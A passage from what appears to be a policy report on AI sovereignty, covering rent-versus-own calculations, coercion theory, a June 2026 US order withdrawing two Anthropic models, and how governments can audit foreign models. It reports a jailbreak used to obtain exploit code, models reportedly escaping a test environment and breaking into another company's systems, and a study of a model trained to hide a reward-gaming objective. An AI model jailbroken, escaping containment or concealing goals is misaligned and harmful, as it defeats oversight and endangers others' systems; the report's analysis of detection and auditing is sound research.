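The formula doesn't establish Singh and Sengupta's conclusion that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely the best options. With the values above, full openness is best at any exposure cost up to 0.4 and isolation is best from 2 upwards, and the paper doesn't estimate where real countries fall. The formula does show where two of the positions differ. Someone who wants to rely on shared systems probably thinks λp is low, and someone who wants a national model probably thinks it is high. They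 may also disagree about α. At an exposure cost of 0.8, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the best level of openness from 0.375 to 0.125.

Singh and Sengupta use 0.7 for India when they calculate which sovereignty spending is worthwhile. They cite an old estimate that each rupee of public money costs the Indian economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees to raise. Dividing by 0.7 gives a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1 that each programme's return must exceed. But the return is in index points and the cost is in rupees, so somebody must first decide how many rupees a point of sovereignty is worth.

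Their practical advice for India doesn't depend on the threshold. They recommend that India match spending on datasets with spending on computing time, so that neither goes unused, and adapt models for fields such as health and farming instead of trying to build frontier models. India would maintain its research partnerships and keep importing chips and tools, but it would run sensitive public services on machines in India, write exit clauses into its contracts and have domestic fallbacks for critical work.

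### What the planner's model leaves out

The sovereignty index S depends only on spending, not on openness, so a country could move every ministry onto a hosted foreign model without changing its score. All the danger of dependence therefore has to be included in λp. The formula for O* also omits the size of the budget, so a rich Gulf state and a poor country with the same weights would choose the same openness, even though the Gulf state could afford far better protection.

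Treating openness as a single number also hides the choice between downloading an open-weight model and renting a hosted one, which is the choice that matters most to supporters of a fallback. Both count as openness, but a foreign government can switch off only the hosted model.

The calculation also omits the possibility of a sudden cut-off. Its exposure cost builds up smoothly, whereas a dependent state might lose nothing for years and then lose a service overnight. A planner worried about a cut-off needs to know how likely it is, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage a fallback would prevent.

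### Renting, owning and keeping a fallback

A simpler comparison, with illustrative numbers, can include the cut-off. Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 a year to a state after the supplier's fees. A weaker national model is worth 80 and costs 10 a year, which leaves 70. If the supplier or its government withdraws the foreign model, the state loses 40 that year. A fallback costs 1.5 a year and cuts that loss to 10.

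If r is the chance of revocation in any year, renting alone yields 100 − 40r on average and renting with a fallback yields 98.5 − 10r. The fallback saves 30 whenever access ends, so it gives the higher average when 30r exceeds 1.5, that is, when r is above 5 per cent.

| Yearly chance of revocation | Renting alone | Renting with a fallback | National model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 98.5 | 70 |
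| 5% | 98 | 98 | 70 |
| 10% | 96 | 97.5 | 70 |
| 20% | 92 | 96.5 | 70 |
| 50% | 80 | 93.5 | 70 |

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the June 2026 order turned revocation from a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one, but a finance ministry can't tell from a single event whether r is 2 per cent or 20. The choice between renting with a fallback and owning hardly depends on r. Even if the state lost access every year, renting with a fallback would yield 88.5, compared with 70 from owning. A national model as good as the foreign one would yield 90, still less than the 97.5 from renting with a fallback at a 10 per cent chance of revocation.

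The result is more sensitive to how bad a cut-off would be. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, owning is the better choice on these numbers if the loss would exceed 285 even with the fallback running, which is nearly three years of the foreign model's benefits. A loss that large is hard to imagine for translation or routine casework, but easier to imagine for a state that loses its best cyber defences during a war.

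Allas compares sovereignty to insurance but notes that, unlike insurance, a domestic capability can produce knowledge, skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. If those were worth 10 a year, the national model would yield 80 instead of 70. That would narrow the gap but not close it, and the state could get some of the same skills by running and adapting its fallback.

Assured access reduces r, the chance of revocation. Suppose an agreement lowered it from 10 to 4 per cent. This would be worth 2.4 a year (6 per cent of 40) to a state without a fallback, but only 0.6 to a state with one. So a government that already has a good fallback shouldn't make large concessions for a promise of continued service, and might do better to ask for the right to inspect the model.

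### Faults that nobody notices

The comparison has so far assumed that the foreign model works properly until somebody withdraws it. But a hosted model might contain an undetected fault, or somebody might have altered it to favour another country's interests. Multiplying the yearly probability of each event by the loss it would cause, then adding the results, gives an expected yearly loss.

National models can have hidden faults too, so the comparison depends on how much more a state would expect to lose from such faults in a foreign model. At a 10 per cent chance of revocation, renting with a fallback is ahead of owning by 27.5 (97.5 − 70). Owning is therefore better only if the expected yearly loss from undetected faults or manipulation is more than 27.5 higher for the foreign model than for the national one. A state can examine its own model, and a foreign government would find it harder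 to tamper with. But a weaker national model may make more ordinary mistakes.

One way to reach 27.5 is an extra 5 per cent chance each year of a fault in the foreign model that does 550 worth of damage. Whether that is plausible depends on what the state uses the model for, and evidence is hard to collect because nobody has detected the faults in question.

A government could also build a national model and use it only for its most sensitive work. If that work is a tenth of the total and the foreign model does the rest, with the national model as its fallback, the foreign model provides 90 and the national model 8. Subtracting the national model's cost of 10 and an expected revocation loss of 0.9 leaves 87.1. The threshold falls from 27.5 to 10.4, but it still exceeds the 10 a year that the foreign model would contribute to the sensitive work. This makes sense only where a hidden fault could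 do more harm than the work is worth, as it might when an intelligence service is judging whether a neighbour is about to attack. An open-weight model on the state's own machines would stop outsiders changing the model at much lower cost, but the state would also import any fault already in the weights.

Revocation and lack of audit are therefore separate risks that call for different remedies. Officials can switch to a fallback when a service stops, but they have no signal to switch when a model gives a subtly wrong answer. A fallback reduces the loss from such errors only if staff regularly run both models on the same cases and investigate differences in the answers. A right to examine the weights might reveal a fault, but it wouldn't keep the service running if access were revoked. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly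 lists changing suppliers, auditing systems and maintaining essential services during disruption as separate parts of digital sovereignty.

The strongest argument for a national model is that it addresses both risks at once. But on these numbers it is a very expensive way to address revocation, so the case for it depends mostly on what a state can't find out about a foreign model.

### When every state protects itself

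Each state in these calculations chooses alone, and its choice has no effect on the others. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, drop that assumption and find that policies that are sensible for each country can leave all of them worse off. Their basic model is about payments and other financial services, and it assumes the following:

- One country, the hegemon, controls a global service. All the other countries are identical.
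- Every other country has a home alternative that only its own banks can use.
- The global service improves as more banks around the world use it, and each home alternative improves as more domestic banks use it.
- Governments set their taxes, subsidies and restrictions first and can't change them afterwards.
- The hegemon then makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it demand and threatens to cut it off if it refuses.
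- Prices stay constant.

A bank will agree to a demand as long as agreeing costs less than being cut off. The hegemon therefore asks for the whole difference between what the bank earns with the global service and what it would earn without it. However useful the service is, the bank ends up no better off than if it had lost access.

In the rental comparison, a country gets 100 with the foreign service and 60 without it, so the hegemon can demand 40 and leave the country with 60. The government expects this, so it bans the foreign service and builds up the home alternative, which gives the country 70. Every other government reasons the same way. The hegemon gets nothing, and each country ends up with 70 instead of the 100 it could have had without the threat.

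In the basic model, every country withdraws completely. Clayton and colleagues prove that all the countries except the hegemon would have been better off if nobody had been able to make threats. The hegemon would have been no worse off, since it collects nothing either way. In their more general version, complete withdrawal is an extreme case, but countries still tend to withdraw too much. Each country that leaves makes the global service less useful to those that remain, which gives them a reason to leave as well. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

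The hegemon can avoid this outcome by limiting its own power. If it could bind itself to take only 10, each country would keep 90 and stay, and the hegemon would collect 10 from each instead of nothing. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article by the same three economists in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, interprets the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization partly as ways the United States limited its own power to reassure countries that depended on it. Their theory explains why such a promise would be valuable, but not how a government that can change its laws could make it believable. That is also the main difficulty with assured access.

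### How well the theory fits AI

Clayton and colleagues say in the IMF article that their argument also applies to artificial intelligence, because it has economies of scale. Unlike with payments, a country that leaves a shared model doesn't make the model's answers worse for the others, but each of them has to pay more of the training cost, as with the third stack. The departing country has no reason to count that extra cost when it decides to leave. Developers also sell to companies and private users, so a few small governments could leave without much effect, but a departure by the whole European Union would matter much more.

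Coercion also changes the comparison between renting and owning. Owning was much worse when the only danger was an occasional cut-off. But if the supplier's government used the threat of a cut-off to demand as much as it could every year, renting without a fallback would leave the state with 60, while owning would give it 70. A state with a fallback would still do better to rent. It loses only 10 in a cut-off, so it would refuse any larger demand and keep at least 88.5.

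A fallback may therefore protect a state while harming everyone else much less than a national model that ministries have to use. In the payments model, a home alternative becomes good only if domestic banks use it, which takes business away from the global service. An open-weight model is already good when the state downloads it, so the state can keep it in working order by running a small share of its work on it, while still paying for the foreign model.

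The theory is about threats, but governments sometimes cut off access for other reasons. A government that bans exports of a model because it considers the model dangerous may have no demand that a customer could meet. A fallback would still help the customer in that case, but a promise by the hegemon to demand less would not.

### How much of an alternative is enough

A small alternative can provide a lot of protection, because a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control. Clayton and colleagues derive a formula for how much more expensive a group of foreign inputs becomes when the hegemon withholds its share, ω, of them. If the inputs are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the cost is multiplied by 1/(1 − ω). It becomes 20 times as high at a share of 95 per cent, about 7 times at 85 per cent and twice at 50 per cent. The full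 measure of power is less extreme because it accounts for buyers switching to domestic suppliers.

*Geoeconomic pressure*, by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, gives Russia as an example. Before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut the share of its imported financial services coming from the United States and its allies from 94 to 84 per cent. They estimate that this roughly halved those countries' financial power over Russia, and that it helps explain why the sanctions had less effect than expected.

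Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries should diversify the few inputs for which they depend most on one supplier and have the fewest alternatives, rather than withdraw from trade in general. They haven't measured how much power AI gives the United States. Their estimates use 2019 data and separate only finance from all other goods and services. But their formula suggests that a state that gets all its frontier models from American companies would gain more from moving the first tenth of its work elsewhere than from moving the second.

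China is the obvious alternative supplier, which makes the assumption of a single hegemon a problem. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two hegemons that trade with each other while competing for power over everyone else. They examine containment, in which one hegemon limits what it sells to its rival and presses other countries to stop buying from that rival. The United States did this with Huawei's mobile networks, and each European country that dropped Huawei made Huawei's equipment less attractive to the rest. A second producer state gives dependent states an alternative, but it also gives Washington a reason to penalize those that switch.

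## Whether access can be withdrawn: the American order of June 2026

In June 2026 an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models from all customers, American and foreign. Some American organisations regained access to one model after two weeks, and the public regained access to the other after nearly three weeks. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in use. Any estimate of how likely revocation is, or how much harm it would do, has to start from this case.

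### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cyber security.

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not apply to American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore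 shut both models to everyone that evening. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. The exemption covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

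| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access |

### Two accounts of the reason

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered.

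David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

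Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. After two weeks of tests, it reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

Anthropic's results call for some caution, because it was testing its own product and badly wanted it back on sale, but it did publish them. James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Washington research centre CEPA, thinks the government overstated the danger and should have released some of its evidence if it had any. The outcome of the dispute is consistent with either side's account. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This gave the government the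 fix it wanted, though Anthropic never conceded that the original fault was serious.

Some observers suspected that the order stemmed from the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that breaking with Anthropic had been right. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which makes it harder to attribute everything to a quarrel with one company. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cyber security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity, because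 he thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The motive affects whether foreign customers could foresee another withdrawal. A government that acts when danger reaches a known level is somewhat predictable. If the order arose partly from a domestic feud, ministries in Paris and Canberra lost a service for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

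### How one letter stopped a worldwide service

Export controls usually rely on published lists of goods, software and technology, but the June order came in a private letter to one company. Lawyers call it an "is informed" letter because the regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, to inform a company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

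The letter formally required a licence and did not ban anything, but in practice a company with hundreds of millions of users could not get licences for its foreign users over a weekend.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

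The most important change was that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that a foreigner who uses software on a supplier's servers does not receive an export, provided the supplier transfers no source code or technology. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. A foreign health ministry that queries a hosted model receives only text, so under the older view nothing the law controls has left the United States.

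The letter also treated the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests it might be hacking tools, which the regulations already cover, since an answer that helps a user attack a network could count as information for using them. That argument would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking translation and bookkeeping too only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to tell the difference, which the two sides disputed.

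Finally, the regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but the letter extended it to every foreign person anywhere. A Canadian accountant therefore needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent". Rozenshtein, writing before the legal grounds were known, thought the framework at least plausible on its face.

### The AI Diffusion Rule as a forerunner

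The Biden administration had already tried to control frontier models through export law. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, also added the weights of certain advanced models to the export control list.

That rule would have been much easier for an ally to plan around than the June order, which came without consultation, took effect immediately and listed no favoured countries. The government published the earlier rule, invited comments and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule controlled copies of a model's weights, and ordinary use of a hosted model involves no copy. It also favoured close partners, and a legal summary on JD Supra lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the destinations eligible for one of its exceptions.

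The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That removal offers foreign customers only limited reassurance, because the June letter did not depend on the entry, and customers could not tell from the published controls on AI models that such a letter was coming.

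As a partial remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical characteristics that make a model worrying, using an existing holding category for new technologies. Customers would then know roughly which models were at risk.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint described Fable as "integral to building and operating its platform". Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable.

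The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said companies that build on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. A short withdrawal can easily escape review because it may end before a judge reaches the main question.

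Congress might answer the question instead. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that existing law probably doesn't reach that far, because Congress would otherwise have little reason to pass it. The Senate was also working on several other bills about Chinese access to American chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

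The November chip rule treats remote access more cautiously than the June letter did. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The controlled item is still a chip, so the rule doesn't depend on the theory that using a computer from abroad is itself an export. The department now has a safer legal basis for restricting Chinese companies, but it hasn't given up the broader claim it made in June.

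### What allies lost and what they did

The British government lobbied for an exemption in the days after the order. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cites a Telegraph report in which one source saw "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for the whole world than for particular allies.

Allies did worse with Mythos than with Fable, since the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. It covered those organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer at an exempted American power company could use Mythos again, while an engineer at a British power company could not. Britain had also lost access to Fable, although its AI Security Institute had helped to test that model's safeguards before the launch.

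Foreign governments reacted angrily. President Macron warned against building on models that might be withdrawn, and some European lawmakers called for the EU to secure its own AI. Rival suppliers moved faster, with China's Zhipu releasing GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoting it as a model any company could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

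Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that none of this was a coincidence. That is probably true of the advertising. But large models take time to train, so Zhipu and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready before the order, which gave them a better sales pitch.

It is also hard to find a large change in allied policy that the order clearly caused. The boom in sovereign AI projects and Britain's expansion of public computing had begun earlier, and the Paris Call doesn't promise continued access. The order strengthened the case for all of these efforts, but governments had other reasons for them, and the effect on spending may take a budget or two to appear.

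The United States lifted the restrictions within weeks. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign customers regained access to Fable on conditions they had no part in negotiating.

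### Earlier withdrawals of digital services

Governments and companies had cut off important software before, though on a smaller scale. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

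Two months after that report, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds just over 49 per cent. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara a few days earlier. According to Reuters, the refiner sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. European sanctions had therefore led an American company to withdraw its software, which is the kind of cutoff that European governments now fear from the United States.

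In all three cases, the supplier cut off more than the law clearly required. Anthropic cut off Americans whom the order didn't cover. Nayara disputed that any law binding in India applied to it. A supplier that faces heavy penalties for serving the wrong customer has good reason to cut off too many people rather than too few, and a contract does little to change that.

The June order applied to anyone who was not American, so a government could no longer assume it was safe because it had stayed off sanctions lists. That assumption had been reasonable after the Microsoft cases, which had named targets that could each see why they were at risk.

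### How much one case can prove

The order settles part of the argument about whether revocation is a realistic danger. The United States can stop a hosted frontier model worldwide in an evening, and at least once it did so without exempting its closest allies. For 18 days, it treated Britain like Russia on access to Fable. Before June, a supporter of relying on foreign models could have argued that this would never happen.

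The case is much less informative about how damaging a cut-off would be. Customers lost models that were three days old, and they could return to the ones they had used the week before. Few ministries could have built anything important on the new models in that time. The mild consequences in June are therefore weak evidence that withdrawing every Claude model, or every American one, after years of use would be harmless.

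The value of a fallback also depends on how long the interruption lasts. In the illustrative comparison of renting and owning, a fallback cost 1.5 a year and saved 30 in a year without the foreign model. If the harm builds up evenly over time, a fallback would save about 1.5 during an 18-day interruption like this one, so a state that expected one every year would roughly break even. The case for keeping a fallback therefore depends on interruptions that last longer or come at a bad moment, such as during a cyber attack.

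Supporters of reliance can also point to the reason the order ended. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The supplier's self-interest thus worked roughly as supporters expect, though it shortened the interruption rather than preventing it. But nobody was trying to extract anything from foreign governments in June. In a dispute with a customer state, Washington would issue the order to harm that customer and would have less reason to end it quickly.

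The episode also involved powers other than withdrawing access. Fable returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The system passes any blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user, but foreign customers had no say in the change. Anthropic had also introduced a rule at Fable's launch that it would keep customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and one of Lutnick's conditions was that it report malicious activity to the American government. These may all be sensible safety measures, but in under a month a foreign ministry using Fable would have seen its supplier withdraw the service, alter it and agree to report on some of its users.

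### Selective access since July

The American government now has a gentler way to influence who gets a frontier model. It can shape the release before customers depend on the model. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first gave the model to a small group of partners, whom it had told the government about. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

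Anthropic's Mythos 5 followed a similar course. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working out with the US government which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have access to it. A foreign bank that wants the best tool for defending its network may therefore need the US government's approval as well as a contract with the developer.

Delay does less harm than withdrawal, because a ministry can't have built its work around a model it never had. Getting a model two months late hardly matters for translation or casework, but it matters a good deal in cyber defence, where an attacker might find a flaw in those two months. Delay is also much harder to object to. A worldwide shutdown makes headlines, but a foreign customer on a waiting list can't easily tell whether the cause is a safety test, a shortage of chips or its government's poor relations with the White House.

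### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to establish a proper legal basis for the power to shut down a model. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to slow down or switch off their most powerful systems. If a model posed a catastrophic risk, the secretary of homeland security could order it slowed down or, as a last resort, shut down, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence.

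In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu uses the June order as an argument for the bill. Lieu says the government had to improvise with a trade law not designed for AI emergencies, and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected the whole world. Lieu wrote the article in response to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

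The bill would improve a dependent state's position in some ways. Officials would act on catastrophic risk rather than the customer's nationality, and they could try milder steps before a shutdown. A supplier that could slow or restrict one dangerous function might not need to withdraw the whole model. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

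But the bill would make worldwide shutdowns a normal power of the American government, with equipment in place to carry them out. Lieu has described the bill without mentioning notice to foreign governments or an exception for hospitals or power grids abroad. Unless Congress also limited the existing powers, the bill would add to them, and the department could still send another "is informed" letter.

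### Whether China could withhold its models

China's government has at least as much legal power over its developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The state also owns small stakes, known as "golden shares", in leading AI companies. It has shown it can make these companies act against their immediate interests. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the chip, although it was better than the Chinese ones they could get.

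China's power to withdraw access depends on how the customer uses the model. It could stop a hosted Chinese service about as quickly as the Americans stopped Fable, but a government that had downloaded the weights would lose only future versions. A regulator could withhold those by leaving an application unapproved, and customers might take months to realise that no release was coming.

For now China has strong reasons not to close its models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Those figures reflect developers looking for cheap models more than ministries choosing a supplier, and most of the rise can't be due to an order that lasted 18 days. But this use gives Beijing influence abroad that it would lose by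 closing its models, and Lewis expects the June order to send China more customers. The draft export controls of October suggest that the government wants the power to restrict releases but doesn't yet want to use it.

A state that uses both an American and a Chinese supplier is therefore fairly safe if only one government restricts access. It is less safe in a crisis between the two governments, such as one over Taiwan, when both might restrict their best models at once.

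## What a government can and cannot learn about a model it does not hold

A ministry with a good fallback can carry on when a supplier withdraws its model, but having one doesn't help it judge whether the model's advice was sound. That requires an audit, in which someone other than the developer examines how the model behaves and why. How much the auditor can learn depends on what the developer is willing to share. The developer has the weights, the training data and its own test results, while a foreign customer usually has only the model's answers.

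### From answers alone to the developer's offices

Most outside examiners have black-box access, so they see only a model's inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which adds some internal signals, and white-box access, which adds the full internal workings and the ability to train the model further.

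A government can measure many things about a model from its answers alone. A ministry can count how often a model translates a regulation correctly, or check whether it scores grant applications from two regions differently. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits for unequal treatment on 1,650 small classifiers, simple AI models that sort cases into two groups. They varied how many questions the auditing program could ask, how large the program was and how much access it had to each model's internals. More questions and a larger program made its estimates clearly more accurate. Access to the internals barely helped, because unequal treatment shows up in the answers.

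Black-box testing is much better at finding a fault than at explaining it or showing that a model has none. It can also understate what a model can do. A customer tests the commercial service, where filters may block dangerous answers and usage limits may keep the number of tests too low for reliable statistics. Testers who get access before release can ask for a version that doesn't refuse requests, but they may have little time. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

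A deeper interface might also show the probability the model gave to each word. If a model recommends one of two bidders, an examiner could then see whether the probability of that choice was close to 100% or close to 50%, without asking the same question hundreds of times. Developers are wary of sharing these probabilities because they can help a rival work out a model's size and design.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean the records that an organisation has when it runs its services on another company's model. These include logs, standing instructions and traces of what AI agents did. A ministry can keep many of these records without the developer's permission. They would show which documents and instructions preceded a piece of bad advice, but not why the model responded to them as it did.

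A state that has the weights on its own machines can test a fixed version of the model as often as it likes, without revealing its test questions to the supplier. It can also watch the model's internal activity and train it further to see what changes. But the weights don't show where a behaviour came from. An examiner needs the training data and the records of which answers were rewarded to find that out. Even these show only what the developer put in, so somebody still has to test what the model learned.

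Inspectors at the developer's offices can also interview staff and read internal logs, if the company lets them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

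*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. A government that reads a favourable audit today is therefore still trusting the developer to some extent.

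The developer doesn't know everything about its model either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users encounter behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests. A government that collects its departments' complaints about a model may find a fault the developer has missed.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose examiners give a model 3,000 typical government tasks, check every answer and find no faults. If the model's true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and smaller when p is higher. The examiners can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When examiners find no faults in a large number of tasks, 3 divided by the number of tasks closely approximates this 95 per cent limit.

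A fault rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 10,000 faults in ten million uses. If 100,000 officials each asked the model five questions a day, they would reach ten million uses in 20 working days.

| Clean trials | Fault rate is probably below | Faults this still allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

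Cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. If an official needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 500 hours. Checking 3 million takes 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 300 people. Another AI model could check them faster, but the state would then have to audit that model.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. A model might give slanted advice only when a document concerns one border dispute. If one task in 100,000 involves that dispute, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 3 per cent chance of including any, yet the subject would come up about 100 times in ten million uses. The overall fault rate would be tiny, but the faults might all fall in the most important work. Researchers have shown that hidden faults can survive testing and safety training.

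Examiners are more likely to find a problem if they test sensitive subjects heavily instead of sampling at random. A foreign ministry knows better than any supplier which disputes a hostile state would want to influence. But 3,000 answers without a problem on one border are little evidence of how the model will answer on another, so the ministry still has to guess which subjects to test.

### Experiments with planted faults

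Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic system that grades answers in training, even where that system rewarded the wrong things, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

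Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective by searching the data, probing the model's behaviour and using tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions over a network, much as a foreign ministry does, and did not find the objective.

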